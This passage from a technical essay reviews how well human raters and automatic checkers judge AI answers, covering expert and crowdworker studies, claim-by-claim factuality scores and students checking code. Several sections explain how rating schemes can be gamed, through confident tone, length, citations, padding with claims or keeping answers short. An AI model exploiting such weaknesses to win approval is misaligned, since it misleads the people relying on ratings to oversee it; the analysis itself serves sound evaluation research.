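On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, compared with 22% for experts without AI help. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, 33% to the novices' 25%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so these comparisons somewhat favor the novices.

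The best model working alone scored 49% on that molecular biology test, about twice the score of novices who had models to help them. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology research questions, it scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. The novices may have scored lower partly because they asked poor questions, used a weaker model or rejected correct answers. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what they were told, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if novices' checks often led them away from correct answers.

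The assisted novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 28% to 21%. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a few participants found the questions posted online and many of the benchmark's answers are wrong.

Those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones score higher. On Diamond, Vals AI measured 31% for GPT-3.5, 84% for o3 (one of the models the novices used) and 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led its table on 1 September 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them. The leading score is 189 right answers out of 198, and errors in the answer key may account for some of the nine misses.

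Suppose that a non-expert with k at 12% rates 198 answers of this quality, on questions of ordinary GPQA difficulty, and accepts 80% of those they cannot judge. They would reject about 33 of the 189 right answers and 3 of the 9 wrong ones, so roughly one in twelve of their rejections would be justified. An expert with k at 53% would reject about 18 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about one in four would be justified. Both estimates assume that the model's errors are no harder to spot than anyone else's, so they probably overstate the raters' accuracy.

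## Rating long answers as a whole

A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer to a question about baldness may run to several paragraphs and contain many true statements, one false one and an important omission. Developers usually ask raters for a holistic rating, meaning one overall score or a choice between two whole answers. The rater has to decide how much a clear explanation makes up for a mistake, and the rating does not record how they decided.

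A factual error can leave a rating almost unchanged because the rater didn't notice it, or because they noticed and didn't much care. If a share p of raters notice an error, and those who do take off d points on average, the average penalty across all raters is p × d. For example, if one rater in five notices the error and takes off two points on a five-point scale, the average penalty is 0.4 points. A friendlier tone that adds half a point would outweigh it. Clearer instructions may be enough to raise d, but raising p usually takes more time or expertise.

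### What experts and crowdworkers look for

Asking raters for their reasons can show what goes into a holistic rating. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law. For each question, taken from one of two Reddit forums, an expert read two answers, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. Some pairs contained a human answer and one from GPT-3, and others contained two human answers. The experts made 260 judgements. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and earned $3.25 for it, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

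The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 comments by crowdworkers who had chosen between answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers' comments. Crowdworkers chose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details more often than the experts did. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

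These counts probably exaggerate the difference. The two groups judged different answers to different questions. The experts also had instructions to look for incorrect information and to say whether each answer covered every part of the question, whereas the crowdworkers' comments were optional. The experts wrote 174 words on average and the crowdworkers 46, so the experts would be expected to mention more things.

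Experts who mentioned accuracy may also have misjudged it, and the study had no answer key to check them against. One question was why people lose hair on top of the head but not at the sides. GPT-3's answer attributed this to a hormone and also suggested that the sides get less sun. The human answer gave a single theory, about scalp tension. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, and noted that both answers left out genetics. Sun exposure is a doubtful explanation of baldness, but including it made the answer look more complete.

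Experts often disagreed with each other. In the four fields with more than one expert, Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The researchers attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities rather than to mistakes. If they are right, the disagreement can't be used to calculate a minimum error rate, because that calculation assumes that one of the two answers really is better.

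Experts still disagree about systems much newer than GPT-3. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five specialists to rank reports from systems that search the scientific literature and write long answers with citations. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. For any two reports, a specialist could prefer either one or call a tie, and two specialists gave the same verdict 55% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference. The researchers say that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but this can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would give 82.9% if 28% of the pairs were of this kind, which would leave 17% on which the specialists held opposite preferences.

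The specialists also scored some reports on separate qualities, and how these scores related to their rankings varied from person to person. One specialist's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims.

Hwang and colleagues also compared specialists who judged questions near their own field with specialists who judged questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. A language model had flagged irrelevant paragraphs, and the specialists reviewed cases where its verdict differed from theirs. They could see the model's reasons. Both groups stood by their own verdict in 15% to 17% of cases. Specialists working near their field switched to the model's verdict more often than those working on their own topic, who more often called the difference a matter of taste. Each group had only four or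 five people, so this is only weak evidence that partial knowledge makes raters more likely to defer.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts and crowdworkers on the same material. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of emotional support, and their median agreement with experts was only 0.33 on weighted kappa. They were judging empathy, though, and rating a kind message too generously is a different failing from overlooking a wrong dosage. None of these studies had crowdworkers and experts judge the same long factual answers, so the size of the difference on such answers remains uncertain.

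### Which errors lower the score

Raters may not know what influenced their scores, so it helps to infer this from the scores themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and sets of how-to instructions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far the score falls when one type of error is present and the others are held fixed.

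Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that misreports its article, lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that the study was unlikely to detect any effect they had.

Some of this ordering is sensible, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a factual error may spoil one step of a recipe. The small weight on factual errors is also hard to interpret, because crowdworkers marked the errors too and missed most of the factual ones. The regression therefore can't distinguish a low p from a low d. The pay suggests that p was low. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they paid £0.60 for checking two texts and report median earnings of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking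 for all ten types of error in both.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found a similar ordering in about 5,000 comparisons of long answers. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best, and factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. But about 70% of these choices were votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and software scored the answers for accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about hired raters.

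Even when raters are asked about accuracy separately, their answers may reflect other qualities of the text. To check this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. A sound recipe for sloe gin, for example, is irrelevant to a question about repairing a bicycle, but every statement in it is still true. Raters gave the mismatched text the lower rating over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, and they correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters' early impression of a text affects their other answers. If so, a good first impression could also lead raters to miss errors.

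### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether sounding confident is one likely source of good impressions. They added instructions, hidden from the raters, to the models' prompts. One told the model to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals. Its last column is the lowest false positive rate consistent with the other two columns, assuming that every text the crowdworkers marked contained an error.

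| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Minimum share of wrong texts that crowdworkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. But each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 50 to 60 texts, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two extra errors and could easily be chance. The researchers also designed the experiment, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The evidence that crowdworkers missed most factual errors in ordinary text is much stronger than the evidence that they missed exactly 91% in assertive text.

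Besides differing in tone, the cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong and may have made them easier to check. A cleaner test would change only an answer's tone and keep its claims the same.

A third group rated how assertive each text was, and their ratings correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, because the question was headed "Persuasiveness" and covered how assertive and persuasive the text was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause, since the assertive texts scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and the cautious texts scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, disclaimed any knowledge of the subject and described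 ordinary gin instead, which raters were right to mark down.

If raters reward assertiveness, training on their ratings might make models more assertive. To look for signs of this, Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, with Cohere's Command. At the same quality score, Llama 2's texts were more assertive. But Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, by a different method, so the comparison lacked a model that had not been trained on ratings. The models also differed in size (13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 52 billion for Command), training data and standing instructions. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, and the team calls its evidence preliminary. A proper test would compare versions of one model before and after training on ratings.

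### Length, citations and formatting

Experts, as well as crowdworkers, often prefer longer answers. Xu and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer would have matched their experts' choice 68% of the time. Their best automatic predictor, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, matched it 69% of the time. WebGPT's raters preferred the longer of two model answers 57% of the time.

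Raters' preference for longer answers has limits. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length until the texts began to repeat themselves. Raters who compared Chinese-language answers for *Cheems* (2025) tended to choose the longer one when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones.

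A longer answer may deserve to win because it covers more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers tried to separate length from quality. They had people compare outputs built to differ in quality, and the better ones were usually longer. They then rewrote the worse output in 300 comparisons to reverse which was longer, and asked returning raters to judge again. They estimate, under an added assumption, that about 66% of the original preference for better outputs, measured above chance, was associated with length. If raters had picked the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length. They warn against calling all of this bias, since length and quality may be naturally linked.

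Citations help raters who follow them, but can also impress raters who don't. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed choices between cited answers to scientific questions. They used two datasets, SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. All the raters could look at the sources. The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over its rival on one feature rose by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

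| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Both groups preferred a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall. The large length effect in ResearchQA may be overstated, because every comparison was between the same two models. If one model's answers were both longer and better for other reasons, some of the preference for them would be wrongly attributed to length. Hou and colleagues also stress that all of these results are correlations.

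The penalty for mismatched citations is only partly reassuring, because a rater can spot a missing reference without opening any sources. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims. *Search Arena* (2025) did, for members of the public using search-based chatbots. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones.

The evidence on formatting is thinner. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared plain prose with versions that used headings, bullet points and bold type, and favoured the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. The margin of error is about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Most of the language models given the same task favoured formatting far more strongly.

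### Designing a rating form

The designer of a rating form must first decide whether the ratings will compare systems or judge single answers. Hwang and colleagues recommend holistic preferences only for comparing systems, where individual tastes can average out over many answers. Preference training also pools many comparisons, but pooling does not remove a bias that most raters share, such as trust in a confident tone.

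When a particular quality matters, the rating form should ask about it directly. Hwang and colleagues had software score how fully each report covered its question. The scores matched the specialists' overall preferences in only about 25% of pairs, but matched their answers to a direct question about coverage in nearly 60%, so an overall preference reveals little about coverage. The extra questions raised the time for three reports from under 50 minutes to 90. At the specialists' average pay of $31 an hour, that raised the cost from about $25 to $47.

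Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had just checked for those errors. A developer who wants accuracy to count should therefore ask for the checks before the overall score. To find out what raters would notice unprompted, a researcher should have different people do the checks and give the overall score, as Hosking and colleagues did.

A yes or no answer to "Is this factually correct?" can easily rest on a first impression. Xu and colleagues asked experts to quote the incorrect passage, explain the mistake and link to a source if they could, which lets someone else verify the objection. Errors that nobody notices still go unreported, and one question about accuracy still covers every statement in the answer, which is the reason to check claims one at a time. A rating form should also let raters say that they couldn't check an answer, so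 that the developer doesn't count a guess as approval.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, removed citations from long answers before comparing them. This prevents citations from impressing raters, but it also removes a way to check the answers. Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters explicit criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passage of each source, which seems better whenever the rating is meant to measure accuracy.

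Putting every answer in the same format is meant to remove the influence of layout, but it may put some answers at a disadvantage. Hwang and colleagues did this with all their reports, and the specialists then ranked those from one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic scores did. The researchers suspect that the conversion spoiled Elicit's intended layout.

Some comparisons in each batch should test the raters. Mismatched answers show whether a bad impression affects how raters answer the question about facts. Pairs in which the worse answer is longer show how much length influences raters. To test tone, a designer can take an answer with a known error, write a cautious and a confident version that make the same claims, and show each to different raters. If raters accept the confident version more often, the difference estimates how much tone alone raises the false positive rate.

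## Rating long answers claim by claim

A rater who gives one verdict on a long answer can miss a false statement by reading past it. In claim-level rating, someone splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and the rater must judge each one separately. Splitting the answer also removes most of the confident wording and tidy layout that can sway a rating of the whole answer.

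Rating each claim usually takes more work than rating the answer as a whole, and it measures something different, because an answer in which every claim is true can still mislead readers or leave out what they most needed to know.

### From an answer to a score

The best-known version is FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer procedure whose eight steps end with a corrected answer. Both first split the answer into claims. Whole sentences are too large a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the FActScore data mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information it did not.

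Each claim must then make sense without the rest of the answer. One answer in *Factcheck-Bench* includes the claim "it does not have a king", which nobody can check until "Canada" replaces "it". The same answer describes Elizabeth II as also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. "Other" here means "other than Canada", so the rewritten claim must include those words or give the total as 16.

Opinions are excluded because they can't be checked, and the rater looks for evidence on the remaining claims. Evidence may cover only part of a claim. For example, a page that calls Elon Musk the CEO of SpaceX does not show that he is also its founder and chief engineer. Wang and colleagues allow three final verdicts: true, false and not enough evidence. FActScore checks only whether a chosen source supports the claim, so it counts a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or never mentions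 it.

If an answer contains n claims and the source supports s of them, its FActScore is s/n. A model's score is the average over all the prompts it doesn't refuse. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they nearly meet these conditions.

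Suppose a chatbot writes a fluent biography of Marie Curie containing ten claims. The claims are that she was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, studied at the Sorbonne, married Pierre Curie, married him in 1895, discovered radium, won the physics Nobel Prize in 1905, won the chemistry prize in 1911, died in 1934 and died in Switzerland. She actually won the physics prize in 1903 and died in France, so the biography scores 80%. Another chatbot writes only that she came from Warsaw, studied at the Sorbonne and discovered radium. Its biography scores 100%, although it mentions neither Nobel Prize. Many people comparing the two biographies as wholes would prefer the longer one, and not only because they had missed the errors.

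The assumptions don't always hold, even for biographies. Wikipedia's article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave the year he became ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in its text and 2008 in its table. When two of Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a claim, it was usually because the claim was open to interpretation, and only 21% of the cases were plain mistakes. Weighting all claims equally is harder to defend outside biographies, where a wrong dosage would lower an answer's score no more than a wrong publication date. Wang and colleagues' annotators graded the importance of 678 claims and put 419 in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom.

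Scores also depend on how irrelevant claims are counted. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant to the prompt, and the published scores count such claims as unsupported. PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, scored 71.5%, but about 85% of its relevant claims were supported. It often copied the irrelevant ones from its search results. A reader who wants to know how often the system is wrong needs both figures.

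### Agreement, time and cost

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted the lists of claims, and people revised them, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelancers who had fact-checking experience and had passed a two-hour qualification test then labelled every claim using Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, scored 42.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. Citations did not indicate accuracy in PerplexityAI's biographies, where 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

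The annotation cost $4 per biography. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so this paid for 10 to 16 minutes, or less than half a minute for each of about 34 claims. They could work this quickly because one Wikipedia page usually contained all the evidence. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to search more widely, and they also corrected the answers. Even with a tool that proposed claims and fetched evidence, they needed 15 to 30 minutes for an answer of 50 to 150 words, or two to four minutes per claim. Without the tool, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half.

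The table sets these figures beside the studies of whole-answer rating by specialists in the previous section.

| Study | What raters judged | Time | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two whole answers, with written reasons | 15–30 minutes | $3.25 | Kappa of 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Three whole reports | 45–50 minutes | About $25 | Same verdict on 55% of pairs |
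| Min and colleagues | 26 to 41 claims in one biography | 10–16 minutes, inferred from pay | $4 | Same label on 88% to 96% of claims |
| Wang and colleagues | About 7 claims in one answer, with corrections | 15–30 minutes with the tool | Not reported | Annotators discussed differences until they agreed |

Rating an answer claim by claim costs far more than quick ratings by crowdworkers. It doesn't always cost more than having careful specialists rate the whole answer, since that also takes a long time. At $4 an answer, checking one answer to each of OpenAI's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would cost $124,000.

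Raters agreed clearly more often about claims than about whole answers. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, particularly where most claims deserve the same label, but a rough correction for chance still gives kappas of about 0.7 to 0.9. We should expect higher agreement when raters judge whether one page supports one statement than when they judge which of two answers is better. As with whole answers, though, agreement does not establish accuracy. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that annotators had labelled unsupported in PerplexityAI's biographies and found that three had been wrongly rejected. This check did not cover the claims that annotators had accepted, which would include any unsupported claims they missed.

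None of these four studies had people rate the same answers both as a whole and claim by claim, so the table cannot show how much claim-level rating improves a rater's accuracy. A direct test would plant known errors in answers, show the whole answers to some raters and the separate claims to others, and give both groups the same total time.

### Software that checks claims

Human checking is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Min and colleagues built a program that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. When they used the version of the program that worked best for each system being rated, its estimated score came within 2 percentage points of the score from human labels.

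This is less impressive than it sounds, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the average. A program that labelled claims at random would score every system at 50%, missing the human score by only 7.5 points for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. Min and colleagues also found that the version best at judging single claims was not always the best at estimating the overall score. The version that used ChatGPT as the judge mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated the systems' accuracy. Errors that cancel out do little harm when comparing systems over thousands of claims, but they matter much more in training, which depends on each answer's score.

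Automatic checkers can also mark true claims as unsupported. Wang and colleagues picked some of their answers because an automatic FActScore, using passages from a web search, had found support for less than 20% of the claims. People then checked 55 of those answers and found a false or unverifiable claim in only 24 of them. In most of the others, the program had failed to find or recognise the evidence.

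SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model for the whole procedure. The model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it stands alone, drops irrelevant claims, searches the web and judges the results. SAFE's creators found that it sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduces a similar tool for choosing between two answers. The tool checks the claims in both answers, and a language model then reads all the results and picks the better answer.

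To test the claim-checking tool, Findeis and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other. The answer without planted errors counted as the correct choice. Three people judged every pair. The language model GPT-4o also judged every pair, with two different prompts and with or without the tool.

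| Who chose between the answers | Choices that matched the reference label |
|---|---|
| People, leaving out ties | 77% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, with claim checking | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, with claim checking | 80% |

People called 18% of the pairs a tie. Counting a tie as half right lowers their figure to about 72%. The tool therefore matched the labels more often than people did, but the experiment doesn't show that checking claims made the difference. People chose between whole answers. Even without checking claims, GPT-4o did slightly better than people when its prompt told it to write its own answer first. With only 100 pairs, each figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the tool's lead over people when their ties are excluded could be chance.

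The evidence that the procedure helps the model itself is better. Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search tool without making it follow the steps, and its accuracy did not noticeably improve. The full procedure raised accuracy by 18 points with the simple prompt. Access to evidence seems to help much less when the judge doesn't have to look up each claim. The same may be true of a hurried human rater with a browser, though this experiment did not test that.

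The planted errors also suited the method. A rater can easily isolate a wrong date in a single claim and look it up, which is harder with errors that depend on how claims fit together.

### How the score can mislead

How someone splits an answer into claims affects its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If we split the sentence into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", both claims are wrong and it scores 0%. If we split it into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, it scores 50%.

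Wanner and colleagues applied six methods of splitting, one of them in two versions, to the same 6,000 biographies by 12 models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44. Average scores were between 33.0% and 35.3% for the methods that prompted a language model directly, but only 24.1% for the remaining one, which used grammatical analysis and produced poor claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 ranked third under the grammatical method and first under all the others.

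The choice of software for the rest of the procedure can matter more. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced both the model that splits answers into claims and the model that checks the claims with freely available ones. It gave GPT-4 a score of 50.1%, while the two original versions of the program gave 73.1% and 59.9%. Across ten models, the new scores still correlated with the old ones at more than 0.99. Claim-level scores are therefore much better for ranking models than for measuring how accurate any of them is. This is a serious limitation when measuring the gap between approval and correctness, because the gap depends on the level of correctness, which changed by up to 23 points here with the software.

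A researcher can look for this problem by scoring the same answers with two methods and comparing the number of claims each produces. Wanner and colleagues also recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence does not support, so that the model is not marked down for a statement it never made.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide a falsehood in the answer as a whole. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name. One model, Llama-13b-chat, described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. No such man existed, but the biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim.

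Chiang and Lee corrected for this by grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and requiring the same person's page to support the whole group. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models with and without this correction. It lowered Llama-13b-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and Tulu's from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put Tulu ahead. Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names and gave the models search results that often mixed up the people, so we should expect smaller drops for ordinary questions. A useful warning sign is a mismatch between the number of people an answer appears to describe and the number its sources describe. Llama-13b-chat's biographies appeared to describe 1.0 people on average but drew on pages about 1.7.

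True claims can also combine into bad reasoning. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are right, but the "because" is wrong, and a list of separate facts leaves it out. Wang and colleagues note that their procedure cannot detect recipe steps that are in the wrong order. A sign of both problems is that the splitter has discarded words such as "because", "therefore" and "then". Someone could add a claim for each of these links, but the rater would then have to judge an inference, and there may be no web page that settles it.

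Omissions leave no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that makes only accurate claims, but says that she lost her place in the line of succession without saying how she regained it and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of claims per answer and the share of refusals alongside the score. On their automatic measure, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally accurate, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average and ChatGPT's 37. Even a count doesn't show whether the missing claim was the important one. To find that out, someone who knows the subject has to write down what a good answer must include, or at least read the answer as a whole.

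### Raters who cannot judge a single claim

Splitting an answer into claims helps a rater who could have caught the error but lacked the time or attention. For a rater who lacks the knowledge, the benefit depends on whether a source states the fact plainly. A person who has never heard of Tim Fischer can check his dates in a minute. But in a trial before their main study, Wang and colleagues found that annotators without some knowledge of fields such as genetics and astronomy struggled to find valid evidence on claims in those fields and to decide what it showed.

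In the main study, the automatically retrieved evidence was not enough to settle 222 of 661 claims, so annotators had to search for themselves. About a third of those 222 claims were false, compared with about a fifth of the others. A rater who gives up after a quick search and accepts the claim would therefore accept errors more often than the overall error rate suggests. About 30 claims remained undecided. They concerned specialised subjects, such as genes and black holes, or private details that few people know. The share of supported claims is 71% if these are counted as unsupported and 76% if they are counted as supported.

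The annotators were researchers and graduate students familiar with fact-checking, so ordinary contractors would probably leave more claims undecided, or guess. The earlier model of knowing and guessing, in which a rater can judge a share k of the claims and accepts a share a of the rest, shows what guessing does to the score. If a share c of the claims is true, the rater's score is:

Score = k·c + (1 − k)·a

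If k is 12%, the estimate for non-experts on graduate-level science, and a is 80%, an answer with 80% of its claims true scores 80%, and one with 50% true scores 76%. Even though the rater has checked every claim, a 30-point difference in correctness produces a difference of less than 4 points in score. If finding the right source raises k to 90%, the scores are 80% and 53%.

A claim-level score from human raters still measures their approval, but of each claim rather than the whole answer. The practical advantage is that raters can leave one claim undecided and still rate the others, and a developer can send only the undecided claims to an expert.

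### Training on claim-level scores

If a developer uses claim-level scores as the reward, how the score combines claims determines what the policy learns to include. Under FActScore, adding a claim raises an answer's expected score only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there, so the surest way to score high is to make a few obvious claims. For example, if an answer scores 80%, adding a claim that is 75% likely to be supported lowers its expected score, even if the user would have wanted that claim.

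*FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more factual long answers, uses a different main measure, f1@100, which the creators of SAFE devised to reward detail as well as accuracy. It combines the share of claims that have support with the number of supported claims as a fraction of 100. For an answer with n claims, of which s (at most 100) have support, it works out as:

f1@100 = 2s / (n + 100)

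The ten-claim biography of Marie Curie now scores 14.5% and the three-claim one 5.8%, so the more informative answer ranks higher. But the measure also rewards padding. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of support exceeds s/(n + 100), which is 8/110, or about 7%, for the ten-claim biography. A policy trained on this measure alone would gain by adding a claim that was 90% likely to be wrong. The incentive weakens as answers grow, but an answer with 60 supported claims out of 80 would still gain from any claim with more than a one-in-three chance of support.

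Besides f1@100, FactAlign's evaluation includes FActScore, which penalises padding, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades for helpfulness. Brevity or padding could not easily explain an improvement on all three. All three are automatic, though, so an improvement could still come partly from claims that the software wrongly accepts. For f1@100, FactAlign replaced SAFE's web search with a search of Wikipedia. The resulting counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but the counts of unsupported claims, which are the errors that such training is supposed to remove, correlated at only 0.82.

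To find out whether training on claim-level scores has made a model more factual, a researcher would need people to label claims from its answers before and after training, checking them against sources that weren't used to compute the reward. The researcher should report the numbers of true and false claims per answer as well as the percentage that are true. If the average answer goes from 8 true claims and 2 false ones to 4 true claims and no false ones, the model's FActScore rises from 80% to 100%, but the user gets half as many true claims.

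## Judging programs with a few tests and little time

A rater can check a program by running it, without searching for a source. But the rater has to choose an input and work out the right output, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another. People who judge other people's code also read it, following the logic or looking for familiar mistakes.

### How student raters checked programs

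Wen and colleagues hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, to judge solutions to puzzle-like programming problems. The students could run each program on their own inputs. The web page blocked copying, which made it harder to ask ChatGPT for a verdict. The students spent an average of nine of their ten minutes on programs from the starting model, which had not yet had any preference training.

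Raters often began by looking for code that fails on an edge case, an unusual input such as an empty list. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program checked the bills of the people just ahead of each customer. Wen and colleagues report that raters rejected it easily because the first customer has nobody ahead, so the lookup would crash. The program does mishandle the first customer, but it wouldn't crash. In Python, counting back past the start of a list leads to its end, so the program would use the last customer's bill instead. Raters can reach the right verdict without fully understanding the error.

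If raters could not tell from reading a program whether it was correct, they relied on a few simple tests (2.4 per program in the pilot study), avoiding large numbers and long strings. This was often enough to catch the starting model's mistakes. One of its wrong programs passed 34% of the official tests but failed the first test a rater wrote.

The students' error rate on the starting model's programs was 31.3%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs, counting only problems that the model failed both before and after training. If they accepted other wrong programs at the same rate, they must have rejected more than 31.3% of the right ones, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of these two rates. They therefore had no strong tendency to approve programs before the model was trained. Some of the wrongful rejections may be "unsure" ratings,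 which counted as rejections. After training, both the overall error rate and the share of wrong programs accepted were higher.

### What the verdicts had in common

Two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests, meaning the two that most of the starting model's programs could pass, but at only 0.49 with passing every official test.

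If two raters' verdicts were linked only by the programs' correctness, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation is much higher, so raters must have tended to make the same mistakes, accepting the same wrong programs or rejecting the same right ones. Whether a program passed the two easy tests would by itself account for a correlation of 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35. The rest may come from other shared habits, such as distrusting messy code.

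Hiring more students of the same kind would therefore help only up to a point. If the differences between raters are random, averaging a very large panel would remove them, and we can estimate the panel's correlations by dividing each figure by the square root of 0.63. The panel's average verdict would correlate at about 0.62 with correctness and 0.74 with passing the two easy tests, so it would still be a better measure of whether a program passes a quick check than of whether it works.

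These calculations are rough. Wen and colleagues do not say which programs the correlations cover, and the correlation of 0.49 is higher than the error rates above would normally produce. The correlations may come from a different mix of programs, or from the raters' confidence scores instead of their yes-or-no verdicts.

### How many tests it takes

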